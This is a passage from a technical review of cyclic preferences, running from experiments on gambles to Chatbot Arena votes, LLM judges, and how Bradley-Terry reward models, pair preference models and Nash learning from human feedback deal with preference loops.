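Over all 11 triples, Birnbaum estimated that 18% of students had reverse-loop preferences. The average estimate for the forward loop was 11%, but the evidence for it was much weaker and was statistically significant in only two triples. A purely transitive version of the model failed in eight of the 11.

The 51% estimate is the least reliable of the three. In that triple, 59 students made the reverse loop in the first round but only 39 in the second. The model cannot explain this drop, because it assumes preferences stay the same. The students had ranked the three gambles between the rounds, which may have led some to choose more consistently afterwards. The model fitted the other two triples well.

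Small changes to the gambles reduced the number of loops from 119 out of 200 in the first row to 42 out of 200 in the fourth. The only differences are that A's lowest prize rises from 3 to 5, C's low prizes fall from 5 to 3, and C's top prize rises from 27 to 30.

### The same people over 30 sessions

An estimate of 18% could mean that about a fifth of people always have cyclic preferences, or that most people have them occasionally. To find out which, in an experiment reported in 2021, Birnbaum had each person answer every question 60 times. Twenty-four American students compared the gambles from four of Butler and Pogrebna's most cycle-prone triples, including the first three in the table. They completed 30 short online sessions within two hours and saw each pair twice per session, with the positions swapped to guard against position habits. Birnbaum excluded two students who had answered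 almost at random.

Seven of the remaining 22 students showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time. Three made the forward loop and four the reverse loop. The estimated frequency of cyclic preferences ranged from 8% for one student to 95% for another. For 20 of the 22 students, the most common pattern was a transitive ranking.

Cyclic patterns made up 14% of the total in this experiment. The estimated rate of the reverse loop averaged 5%, compared with 33% for the same four triples in the Warwick data. For the triple where Birnbaum had previously estimated 51%, it was only 2%. The new experiment used dollars instead of pounds, paid only three students, and lined up the prizes in a table with one column for each colour of marble, and any of these changes might have affected the results. The experiment therefore replicated the finding that some preferences are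 cyclic, but not the rate for a particular set of gambles.

One student's answers show how older tests can miss cycles. The student gave mixed answers in the first 21 sessions, then made the forward loop every time in the last eight. The student's overall choice rates still satisfied the triangle inequality in all four triples, as did those of two of the other students with significant cycles.

The experiment also casts doubt on an assumption of the test used by Regenwetter and colleagues, that a person's answers to a repeated question are independent. For 21 of the 22 students, answers tended to differ more between sessions that were further apart, as would happen if preferences drifted gradually instead of changing at random with every question. Birnbaum's own model failed to fit the answers of three students.

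### What response times reveal

The true-and-error model assumes that preferences stay fixed within a session. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) avoid this assumption in a later version of *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* by measuring how long people take to choose. They rely on the well-established psychological findings that people make easier choices faster and with fewer mistakes.

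A common explanation is that people gather evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead. This takes longer when the options are almost equally good, because the balance of evidence moves back and forth, and chance then has more influence on the result. Slow choices are therefore a sign of near-indifference and are more likely to be mistakes.

If noise caused most cycles, most of them should include at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues checked this in two existing datasets of repeated choices between gambles, counting a choice as slow if its average time was above that person's median. The share of cycles in people's majority choices that contained only fast choices was 54% in one dataset and 90% in the other.

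Their main test is stricter. It is designed for cases where the majority choice is misleading, such as a person who leans slightly towards A on most occasions but strongly towards B on a few. A wins most of the choices, although B is ahead when the strength of preference is averaged. Response times can reveal this because strong preferences lead to fast choices. The test accepts that a person prefers A to B only if, for every time limit t,

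P(A) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B) × F_B(t),

where P(A) is the share of choices that went to A and F_A(t) is the proportion of those made within time t. In other words, A must be at least level with B however early the count stops. The table shows two imaginary people who both chose A 12 times out of 20.

| Time limit | First person: choices of A and B so far | Second person: choices of A and B so far |
|---|---|---|
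| 1 second | 5 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
| 2 seconds | 9 and 5 | 7 and 6 |
| 4 seconds | 12 and 8 | 12 and 8 |

The test accepts a preference for A in the first person, but reaches no verdict on the second, whose fastest choices favoured B.

This approach also handles changing rankings. Suppose a person scores every option on each occasion, and the scores vary. A's average lead over B plus B's average lead over C must equal A's average lead over C, so average preferences cannot form a cycle, however much the scores change. If the test accepts every preference in a loop, changing scores cannot explain the loop.

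The first dataset contained 60 people who made 960 choices each. The second contained 30 people who made 200 relevant choices each while lying in a brain scanner. The researchers could test a possible cycle only if response times had settled every preference in it, which was true of 21% of possible cycles in the first dataset and 54% in the second. Of the cycles they could test, 19% in the first dataset and 14% in the second were real violations of transitivity, or roughly 4% and 7% of all possible cycles. The researchers regard these figures as a minimum, because some of the cycles they could not test may also be real.

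The claim that noise cannot explain these cycles is somewhat too strong. The mathematical proof concerns a person's long-run choice rates, but the experiments recorded only 12 or 20 choices for each pair under a given set of conditions. One participant whose cycle passed the test had chosen one gamble over another 12 times out of 20. A fair coin tossed 20 times would land heads at least that often about a quarter of the time. The method also assumes that equally strong preferences produce equally fast choices, whichever option is chosen. If a large prize attracts attention and prompts a quick decision, speed is a poor measure of how strong the preference is.

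### From gambles to text

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that some people's choices are cyclic for reasons other than errors and changes of mind. Regenwetter and colleagues showed that Tversky's data were weak evidence of cycles, but their argument does not explain why so many students later repeated the same loop within a session. On gambles selected to produce cycles, the better-supported estimates are that 14% to 18% of preference patterns are cyclic after correction for error, and that about a third of people show such patterns at least occasionally. On other gambles the rate can be close to zero. In the control triple, one student repeated a loop, while 51 repeated a transitive ranking.

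Cycles seem most likely when options involve a trade-off between features and people compare them one feature at a time. In the 60-person dataset, the ten most common real cycles all came from gambles whose prizes were $1.27 apart, and none came from a second set with prizes $3.13 to $4.96 apart. In one typical cycle, people twice gave up $1.27 in prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then reversed both steps at once by accepting a lower chance for an extra $2.54. The renter who kept trading up to a larger flat made the same kind of choice.

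*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments in which people's choices were much more transitive when the options were presented in a way that made it easier to judge each one as a whole. Some violations remained, and individuals differed greatly.

None of these experiments involved judging text, so any conclusion about chatbot answers is an extrapolation. Annotators who form an overall impression of each answer are likely to be fairly consistent, while those who use a checklist to compare the answers on accuracy, then length, then tone may be more prone to cycles.

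The rates for gambles probably overstate how often annotators have cyclic preferences, because the researchers looked for gambles that would produce cycles. But answers to the same prompt could sometimes form a similar chain. If each answer is slightly longer and more thorough than the last, an annotator might prefer the longer one in every neighbouring pair but prefer the shortest answer to the longest. To find out how common this is, researchers would need the same annotators to judge the same three answers at least twice, with the positions swapped.

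## Cycles in pooled votes on chatbot answers

No published study appears to report how often one person's choices form a loop when they compare every pair among three chatbot answers to the same prompt. The human evidence on chatbots comes from pooled votes instead.

### Why reward-model data rarely test one person

Most prompts in reward-model data have only two answers, which cannot form a loop. When there are more, one annotator has to judge all three pairs of a triple to reveal a three-answer loop in their judgments, and this seldom happens by chance. For example, six answers make 15 pairs and 20 triples, and an annotator who judges five randomly chosen pairs completes only 0.4 triples on average.

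Ratings rule out loops, just as InstructGPT's rankings do. In PRISM, a dataset that Bakshi and colleagues reanalysed, 1,396 people rated up to four answers on a slider from 1 to 100, and numbers always have an order. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. Nearly all of these preferences come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. Because these labels follow the scores, they cannot form a loop either, even if the readers' own preferences did.

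*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) has the design closest to a full test. Six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, drawn from 20 prompts with six answers each. Each set of six was arranged in a circle and every answer was paired with its two neighbours, so nobody compared any three answers in all three pairs. A person could still have revealed a cycle by preferring each answer to the next all the way round. Random choices would produce such a cycle in only 3% of circles, so finding cycles would have been informative, but the paper reports how far the annotators agreed and does not count cycles.

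The comparisons of written summaries that Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020 may contain the data needed. The version that Bakshi and colleagues analysed has 177,467 comparisons for 21,462 posts, or about eight per post. Some labellers may have judged complete triples, but no one seems to have published a count of their loops. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

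### Loops made by language-model judges

Language models can judge every pair cheaply, so researchers have full triples from them. The table combines results from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) and Jahan and colleagues. All the judges are models from 2025 or earlier. Picking each winner by coin toss would produce loops in 25% of triples.

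| Study | Judge | Triples that formed a loop |
|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% |
| *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | Four smaller or open models | 0.8–4.1% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |

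The last three figures may be too high to compare directly, because Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if two of its verdicts already rule out a loop. A low average can also hide a few bad cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, the typical document had no loops, but between a third and a half of documents had at least one, and on the worst document 30% of one judge's triples formed loops.

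Pooling removed the cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. The researchers showed the model each pair of answers in both orders, averaged its preferences over all prompts, and found no majority cycle among 20 chatbots. Pooled human votes may likewise contain fewer cycles than the judgments behind them.

### Xing's test of Chatbot Arena votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena usually write their own prompt and see two answers to it, so researchers cannot look for loops among answers. Instead, they pool the votes from all prompts and visitors and look for loops among the chatbots.

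Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 chatbots, dropped the ties, and kept pairs of chatbots with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes. A Bradley-Terry model fits these 74 win rates with 31 free parameters, one fewer than the number of chatbots, because only differences between scores matter. The votes can therefore break the product rule in 43 independent ways.

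Xing measured the size of the violation as a cyclic share:

1. Convert the win rate in each pair to log-odds.
2. Find the scores whose gaps come closest to these log-odds, giving more weight to pairs with more votes.
3. Square the part of each log-odds value that the scores cannot reproduce, and add up the squares with the same weights.
4. Divide by the same sum for the original log-odds.

Suppose A beats B with log-odds of 0.5, B beats C with 0.5, and A beats C with 0.7, all with equal numbers of votes. The win rates are 62%, 62% and 67%. The product rule requires log-odds of 1.0 for A over C. The best-fitting scores put A 0.4 above B and B 0.4 above C, which gives log-odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, so each pair is off by 0.1. The squared errors add up to 0.03 and the squared log-odds to 0.99, for a cyclic share of 3%.

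The name is misleading because these three chatbots have a clear order and no majority cycle. A majority cycle among three equally compared options would require the share to be at least a third.

In the Arena votes, the cyclic share was 4.2%. Some of this must be noise, since a win rate based on 100 votes can easily be five percentage points off. To estimate how much, Xing used a parametric bootstrap. This meant assuming the fitted Bradley-Terry scores were correct, randomly generating as many votes for each pair as the real data contained, and recalculating the cyclic share. Over 2,000 repetitions, the share averaged 2.5%, and 95% of the simulated values were below 3.5%. Fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

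The Arena votes therefore break the product rule by more than chance would explain, though noise could account for over half of the measured share. The practical effect is small. Compared with the observed win rates, the best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Xing estimates that without the noise, the loss would be about 0.0013 bits, similar to the loss from predicting a 50% win rate when the true rate is 52%.

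The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and was no longer significant when the analysis also included rarely compared pairs.

Xing cautions that pooling votes across many prompts and people can by itself create cyclic patterns. For example, a chatbot that is strong on code and weak on poetry may beat one rival mainly on coding prompts and lose to another mainly on poems. Xing also notes that the analysis covers only the pairs that the platform chose to show. A further weakness is that the simulation treats votes as independent. If some visitors voted many times, or the mix of prompts changed from month to month, the real votes would vary more than the simulated ones, and 2.5% would underestimate the noise.

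Xing's preferred explanation is that voters have limited attention and overlook differences that are hard to notice. Coding prompts, whose answers are difficult to judge, had the highest cyclic share, at 8.1% against the 4.5% expected from noise. Mathematical prompts showed no excess. But the coding result could easily be chance (p = 0.088), and mathematical answers can be hard to judge too. Xing accepts that the votes do not establish the cause.

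### Votes between near-copies

Bakshi and colleagues used a much larger log of 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots, from April 2023 to August 2024, to find which pairs break the product rule. They suspected pairs of near-copies, because of an old argument in choice theory about two recordings of the same piece of music. The recordings share most of what a listener likes or dislikes, so the choice depends on the few details that differ, and the better recording wins more often than its overall appeal would suggest. A choice between one of these recordings and a completely different piece depends more on taste.

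Before looking at any votes, the researchers labelled each pair as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from one company, or unrelated. They then fitted

log-odds of A over B = k × (score of A − score of B),

where k is 1 for unrelated pairs and the data determine its value for each kind of related pair. A k above 1 means that the votes are more lopsided than the scores predict. The researchers repeated the analysis on 135,634 votes from 2025.

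| Relationship | Pairs in the 2023–24 log | k in 2023–24 (95% interval) | k in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes from one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.17 |

A k of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. Individual pairs can differ more from the predicted rate. Under plain scores, one preview version of the model Yi-Large had a 55% chance of beating the other, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

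The 2025 estimates are in the same direction but less certain. The three multipliers jointly differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004), but most of their individual intervals reach 1 or nearly do.

The researchers also tested whether timing was responsible. Arena often compares a new model with its predecessor soon after launch, when the mix of visitors may be unusual. Leaving out each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

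This kind of violation never involves a majority cycle, because a multiplier stretches the gap between two chatbots without changing which one is ahead. Suppose a new version of a chatbot scores 0.4 more than the old version, which scores 0.3 more than a rival from another company. The new version beats the rival with log-odds of 0.7 (67%), and the old version beats it with 0.3 (57%). The multiplier raises the new version's log-odds against the old one to 1.37 × 0.4, or 0.55 (63%). The product rule would then require log-odds of 0.55 + 0.3 = 0.85 (70%) for the new version over the rival, more than the actual 0.7.

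Thurstone's general model allows for this pattern because it lets a voter's impressions of two options be correlated. A voter who dislikes one version's style will probably dislike the other's too, and the two reactions cancel out. If reactions to unrelated chatbots are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between reactions to two versions.

Surface similarity seems to matter most. In the 2025 votes, similar wording predicted lopsided results better than similar meaning did, and knowing whether two models were related added little beyond wording. In a 2024 dataset that includes the text of the answers, formatting was the best predictor, but whether the models were related still mattered.

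These results are difficult to reconcile with Xing's explanation. If voters overlook subtle differences, their votes between near-copies should be close to even, but Bakshi and colleagues found the opposite. Ties may explain part of the conflict. Related chatbots tie more often, so voters who see no difference may be choosing a tie, which removes their votes from the calculation. When the researchers counted ties as half a win for each side, the multiplier for versions fell to 1.19, still above 1. Xing's formula could also fit the result if small differences are easier to spot between otherwise similar answers, but similarity would then help voters' attention rather than strain it.

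Pooling is also a possible cause here. Suppose some voters love long, heavily formatted answers and others hate them. Votes between chatbots from different companies will then depend partly on who happened to vote, while voters comparing two sibling chatbots with the same style will judge them on other things. The pooled votes between siblings would be more lopsided even if similarity had no effect on how any one person compares answers. Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena votes are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

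### What changes on the leaderboard

Correcting for family relationships hardly affects the ranking. Chatbots moved by an average of 2.2 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The largest move was 8 points, enough to change a win rate by about one percentage point. No chatbot moved more than three places, and no related pair swapped order. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated chatbots, so these votes largely determine the scores.

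The error matters more to a company deciding whether its new version is better than the old one. On held-out votes, plain scores gave log-odds for related chatbots that were about 9% too close to zero. In simulations, roughly 260 direct votes between two related chatbots were enough to estimate the win rate to within about three percentage points. An estimate from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off, however many votes it used.

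Bakshi and colleagues also tried a model that can represent true cycles by giving each chatbot several numbers instead of one. It predicted held-back votes almost no better than Bradley-Terry, and did worse on pairs of chatbots it had not seen together. If large cycles were common in Arena votes, this model should have predicted them clearly better than Bradley-Terry.

The near-copy problem may be worse for reward models, because developers often compare two answers from the same model. But the effect may not carry over, because an Arena score describes a chatbot's performance over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on the human comparisons of summaries from 2020. For two summaries from the same model, k was 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24), but it was only 1.02 in the part of the data intended for training. Votes were also less lopsided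 when the summaries were more similar, the reverse of the Arena pattern. The researchers consider the test inconclusive.

### Are majority cycles inevitable?

A mathematical argument suggests that cycles should be everywhere. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), Liu, Long and colleagues require very little of a reward model, only that it gives the higher score to whichever answer the majority prefers. They prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, such a model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They then show that, with n answers and at least three labellers, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

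1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As the number of answers grows, a cycle becomes almost certain.

Three labellers ranking three answers at random can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, of which 12, or 5.6%, give a majority cycle. If 150 answers are ranked the same way and divided into 50 separate groups of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is 0.944 to the power of 50, or about 6%. The chance of a cycle somewhere among the 150 answers is therefore at least 94%, since this calculation leaves out more than half a million other triples.

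The proof depends on strong assumptions about the labellers. Each labeller has a ranking of all the answers, with no ties or mistakes, drawn independently of the other labellers' rankings. In the first version of the theorem, every ranking is equally likely. The second version uses the Luce model, in which each answer has a weight and a labeller fills in the ranking from the top, choosing each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed limits.

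If every ranking is equally likely, the public as a whole is evenly split on every pair, and each majority depends on who happened to vote. Arena votes are very different. If 32 chatbots were equally popular, all differences in their win rates would be noise, and about 43/74 (58%) of the squared log-odds would be cyclic, whereas Xing measured 4.2%.

The Luce version is more realistic. If two answers have weights a and b, a labeller ranks the first above the second with probability a/(a + b), the Bradley-Terry formula. Choice rates in the wider population therefore obey the product rule exactly, and the answer with the larger weight always has the majority. Cycles appear only because a limited number of labellers voted. If one answer has twice the weight of another, two-thirds of people prefer it, but it would lose a vote among three labellers 26% of the time and almost never lose among 301.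 Liu and colleagues note that the constants in this version depend on the number of labellers. The cycles are real if only those labellers' preferences matter, but they are sampling error if the labellers are a sample of a larger public.

A cycle can be nearly certain even when the cyclic share is small. When many answers have weights within fixed limits, some must be almost equal, and a few votes can turn these into a loop. A loop of 51% majorities counts the same in the theorem as a loop of 80% majorities. In Xing's measure, a pair with a 51% majority contributes about 1/600 as much as a pair with a 73% majority and the same number of votes. A reward model that misorders nearly equal answers also makes only a small error in the predicted choice rates.

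Larger cycles could persist in a big population if people fall into groups with different rankings, a possibility the Luce model does not allow for. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found signs of such groups in human answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. They estimated that 59% of the choices came from a ranking that protected children and pregnant women, 26% from one that favoured doctors and executives, and 15% from a third. They inferred these rankings statistically, without independent evidence that the groups exist. Such groups would also produce a cycle only if their rankings conflicted in a particular way, as in the three-voter example.

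Xing's small cyclic share is evidence against large cycles of this kind among chatbots, but it doesn't show whether preferences cycle among answers to a single prompt. The theorem is about such answers, and a reward model has to score them. Voters' preferences could form a cycle on one prompt and the opposite cycle on another, and the two would cancel out in the pooled votes. To detect such cycles, researchers would need many people to vote on every pair from the same small set of answers.

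## What a Bradley-Terry model does with cycles

A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single score. When annotators' preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can reproduce them all, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends partly on what the annotators preferred and partly on which pairs they happened to compare.

### A pure cycle

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A group split equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would vote this way. If annotators compare each pair 300 times, every majority wins by 200 votes to 100.

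Each option wins 200 votes against one rival and 100 against the other, so all three have the same record. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, while a model that predicted the true rates would reach 0.637. The difference of 0.057, or 0.08 bits per comparison, is small because a two-thirds majority is not far from an even split. Three options that people couldn't tell apart would also get equal scores, so the scores alone are not enough to detect a cycle.

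Suppose that nobody compares C with A. The remaining votes give A odds of 2 to 1 over B, and B odds of 2 to 1 over C. By the product rule, A's odds over C are 4 to 1, so the model predicts that people will choose A over C 80% of the time. They actually do so 33% of the time. The model matches the recorded vote shares exactly, so developers can't detect this error from the training loss. If they later collected the missing votes, the avoidable loss on them would be 0.74 bits per comparison, nine times the figure for the balanced data.

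Leaving out a different pair produces a different order:

| Missing pair | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All equal | | |
| C and A | A, B, C | A over C, 80% | 33% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B over A, 80% | 33% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C over B, 80% | 33% |

Comparing a pair less often than the others also has this effect, even when people's preferences stay the same. If annotators compare C with A half as often as the other pairs, the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 58% of the time. If they compare C with A a tenth as often, the prediction rises to 74%.

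### Total wins decide the order

During training, each vote pulls the scores of two options apart or together. The scores settle when the pulls on every option cancel, which happens when, for each option i,

Σ n(i,j) × p(i,j) = Σ n(i,j) × σ(r(i) − r(j)).

Here n(i,j) is the number of times annotators compared i with j, p(i,j) is the share of those votes that i won, and both sums run over all the rivals j. The left side is the number of votes i won, and the right side is the number the model predicts. The fitted model therefore gets each option's total wins right, but it can be wrong about how many of those wins came against each rival.

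If annotators compare every pair equally often, ranking options by score is the same as ranking them by total wins. Of any two options, the model predicts that the one with the higher score will win more often against every third option and win more than half of their direct comparisons, so it has more predicted wins in total. It also has more actual wins, because each option's predicted total matches its actual total.

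Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version of the proof for unlimited data, following an earlier theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) interprets the Borda count as favouring the answer with the largest expected advantage over a randomly drawn rival.

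When some pairs are more common than others, the total-wins rule still holds but no longer gives the Borda ranking. More generally, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true choice rates and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. In the balanced cycle, this divergence is the 0.08 bits. Training finds the scores that minimize the weighted average. A pair that nobody compared has a weight of zero, so the prediction for it doesn't affect the loss.

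### Separating the scores from the cycle

The compromise is easier to see by splitting the log-odds into a ranked part and a circular part, as Singh and Davidov did in their three-option example. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, showed how to do this for any set of pairwise comparisons. Let Y(i,j) be the log-odds of choosing i over j. The method looks for the scores s that minimise

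Σ n(i,j) × [s(i) − s(j) − Y(i,j)]²,

and then writes

Y(i,j) = [s(i) − s(j)] + R(i,j).

The bracket is the score part and R is the cyclic part. For every option, the values of R against its rivals, weighted by the number of comparisons, add up to zero, so R does not raise or lower the option's overall score. The weighted sums of squares of the two parts add up to that of the original log-odds, which is why Xing could express the cyclic part of the Arena votes as a percentage.

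When annotators compare every pair among n options equally often, the solution is simply an average:

s(i) = (1/n) × Σ Y(i,j).

Jiang and colleagues identify this formula with the Borda count. The two match exactly if Y is the win rate minus the loss rate. If Y is the log-odds, they match closely as long as the votes are not too lopsided, because log-odds are then almost proportional to the win rate minus 50%. In the pure cycle, each option has log-odds of 0.69 against one rival and −0.69 against the other, so every average is zero and the preferences are entirely cyclic.

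Xing proves that the Bradley-Terry fit nearly matches the least-squares fit when all the log-odds are small. The fitted scores are the same apart from an error that shrinks with the cube of the log-odds. The model keeps the score part and discards the cyclic part, and the resulting loss in nats is about one-eighth of the average squared cyclic part. For the pure cycle, this rule gives 0.69² / 8 = 0.060 nats, or 0.087 bits, close to the exact figure of 0.082 bits. For the Arena votes, it gives 0.0038 bits, and the actual loss was 0.0034 bits.

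The cyclic part consists of inconsistencies within triads and inconsistencies that appear only around longer loops. If annotators compare A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, there is no complete triad to check, but the four comparisons can still form a cycle. Jiang and colleagues suggest using this distinction to judge how far to trust a ranking. In their example, diners' preferences may form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all diners prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistencies are mostly local, so the ranking is reliable for the groups but not for the foods within them. A reward model trained on such preferences could separate good answers from bad ones but order the good ones almost arbitrarily.

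### When the fit reverses a majority

A cyclic part can change the ranking even when the majorities form no loop. In Xing's example of uneven attention, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds in each pair are the difference in value multiplied by the attention people pay to it:

- **A over B:** 1 × 0.4 = 0.4
- **A over C:** 2 × 0.2 = 0.4
- **B over C:** 1 × 2 = 2

The majority favours the better option in every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons per pair ranks B above A. It gives B a score of 1.11, A a score of 0.98 and C a score of 0.

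| Pair | True choice rate | Fitted choice rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

Total wins explain the reversal. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 votes and B wins 40 + 88 = 128, so B's large margin over C more than makes up for its loss to A.

For three options compared equally often, the least-squares split sets the fitted gap between A and B to the log-odds from their direct comparison minus one-third of the total around the loop. The loop total is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so the gap is 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27. The exact Bradley-Terry gap has the same sign but is closer to zero, at −0.12, because log-odds of 2 are too large for the approximation to be accurate.

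The cyclic share in this example is 31%, far above the 4.2% in the Arena votes, but a much smaller share can reverse a close pair. Suppose people choose A over B 52% of the time, B over C 75% and A over C 69%. The cyclic share is only 2.6%, but A wins 121 votes and B wins 123, so the fit again puts B first. This error matters less because people are almost evenly divided between A and B.

Both reversals depend on C. Without it, the model would be fitted only to the direct votes and would rank A first. In Xing's example, A also moves ahead if annotators compare A with B more than about 1.4 times as often as each of the other pairs. A developer who fills the training data with weak answers could therefore change the order of two strong ones, even though no annotator changes their mind about either.

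Whether B's first place is a mistake depends on why people prefer B so strongly to C. A supporter of the Borda count could argue that a large majority is evidence of a large difference in quality. In Xing's story, the majority is large only because the difference is easy to notice. An alternative method is the Kemeny ranking, which contradicts as few votes as possible and gives A, B, C here. Jiang and colleagues point out that the Kemeny ranking is computationally very hard to find when there are many options, whereas least-squares scores are easy to calculate.

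We cannot tell from choice rates alone which explanation is right. Xing proves that, whatever values we assign to the options, some combination of attention and built-in tendencies would produce the same votes. Even a perfect Bradley-Terry fit does not show that the scores measure quality. If annotators give every answer in a familiar format the same bonus, the product rule still holds and the bonus becomes part of the reward.

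### Reward models that rarely see three answers

The calculations so far give each option its own adjustable score. A neural reward model instead calculates the score from the text of the prompt and the answer, using the same parameters for every prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that the exact link with the Borda count requires unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. In practice, sparse data and shared parameters obscure this link.

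If each prompt has only two answers, a sufficiently flexible model can match every choice rate in the data, but cycles can still affect how it generalizes from one prompt to another. Suppose each prompt offers two of three styles, and people prefer thorough answers to concise ones, concise answers to warm ones, and warm answers to thorough ones, each two-thirds of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, a model that scores answers by style alone will give all three styles the same score.

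A model that also takes account of the prompt can rank answers differently for different prompts. Suppose the coding prompts in its training data compare thorough answers with concise ones, and concise with warm, but never warm with thorough. The model can fit these votes by ranking thorough above concise above warm for code, and it will then predict that 80% of people prefer the thorough answer to the warm one. Comparisons on other kinds of prompt may move this prediction closer to the truth, depending on how much the model carries over from them. The formula and the vote counts alone are not enough to work out how much that is.

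The way developers build pairs can also remove cycles from the data. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come from two independent sources, the preferences always fit a Bradley-Terry model. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the source of preferred answers to its probability under the source of rejected ones. Developers produce such data when they pair a strong chatbot's answers with a weak one's and label the strong one's as preferred. A Bradley-Terry model's good fit to these pairs is therefore not evidence that human judgments are free of cycles.

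Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO avoids the errors a reward model makes on unfamiliar answers but still assumes one score per answer. In DPO, the score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original probability. Balanced data from a pure cycle would make the three scores equal, so training would leave the relative probabilities of A, B and C unchanged.

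### Scoring pairs instead of answers

An alternative to giving each answer a single score is a pair preference model, which takes the prompt and both answers as input and outputs the probability that a person prefers one to the other. It can represent any cycle because its predictions for different pairs don't have to fit a single ranking.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two practical drawbacks of models that take two answers as input and predict which is preferred. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 predictions, while a reward model needs only 100 scores. The prediction can also change when the two answers swap places in the input. Shuffling their order during training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

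Their own general preference model avoids both drawbacks by giving each answer several numbers. In the simplest version, an answer has two numbers, u and v, and the log-odds of choosing i over j are

λ × [u(i) × v(j) − v(i) × u(j)],

where λ is a scale that the model calculates from the prompt. Swapping i and j changes only the sign, so the order of the answers makes no difference. If v is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes λ × [u(i) − u(j)], which is the Bradley-Terry model.

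To reproduce the pure cycle, place the three answers at equal distances around a circle:

| Answer | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

For A over B, the bracket is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, and it is the same for B over C and for C over A. With λ set to 0.8, all three log-odds are 0.69, so each answer beats the next two-thirds of the time. More complicated patterns need more numbers per answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can represent any set of pairwise preferences if each answer has enough numbers.

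The two-number model's extra flexibility does not solve the problem of missing pairs. If nobody compares C with A, the model can fit the other votes with either C or A ahead, and which one it predicts depends on details of its training. The Bradley-Terry model makes a definite prediction for the missing pair, but it may be wrong.

### What to train the chatbot towards

Without a score for each answer, developers need a different goal for the chatbot. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats training as a game between two chatbots. A chatbot's policy, written π, is the probability that it gives each possible answer, and P(π over π′) is the probability that a person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from a rival policy π′. The goal is

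π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π over π′)],

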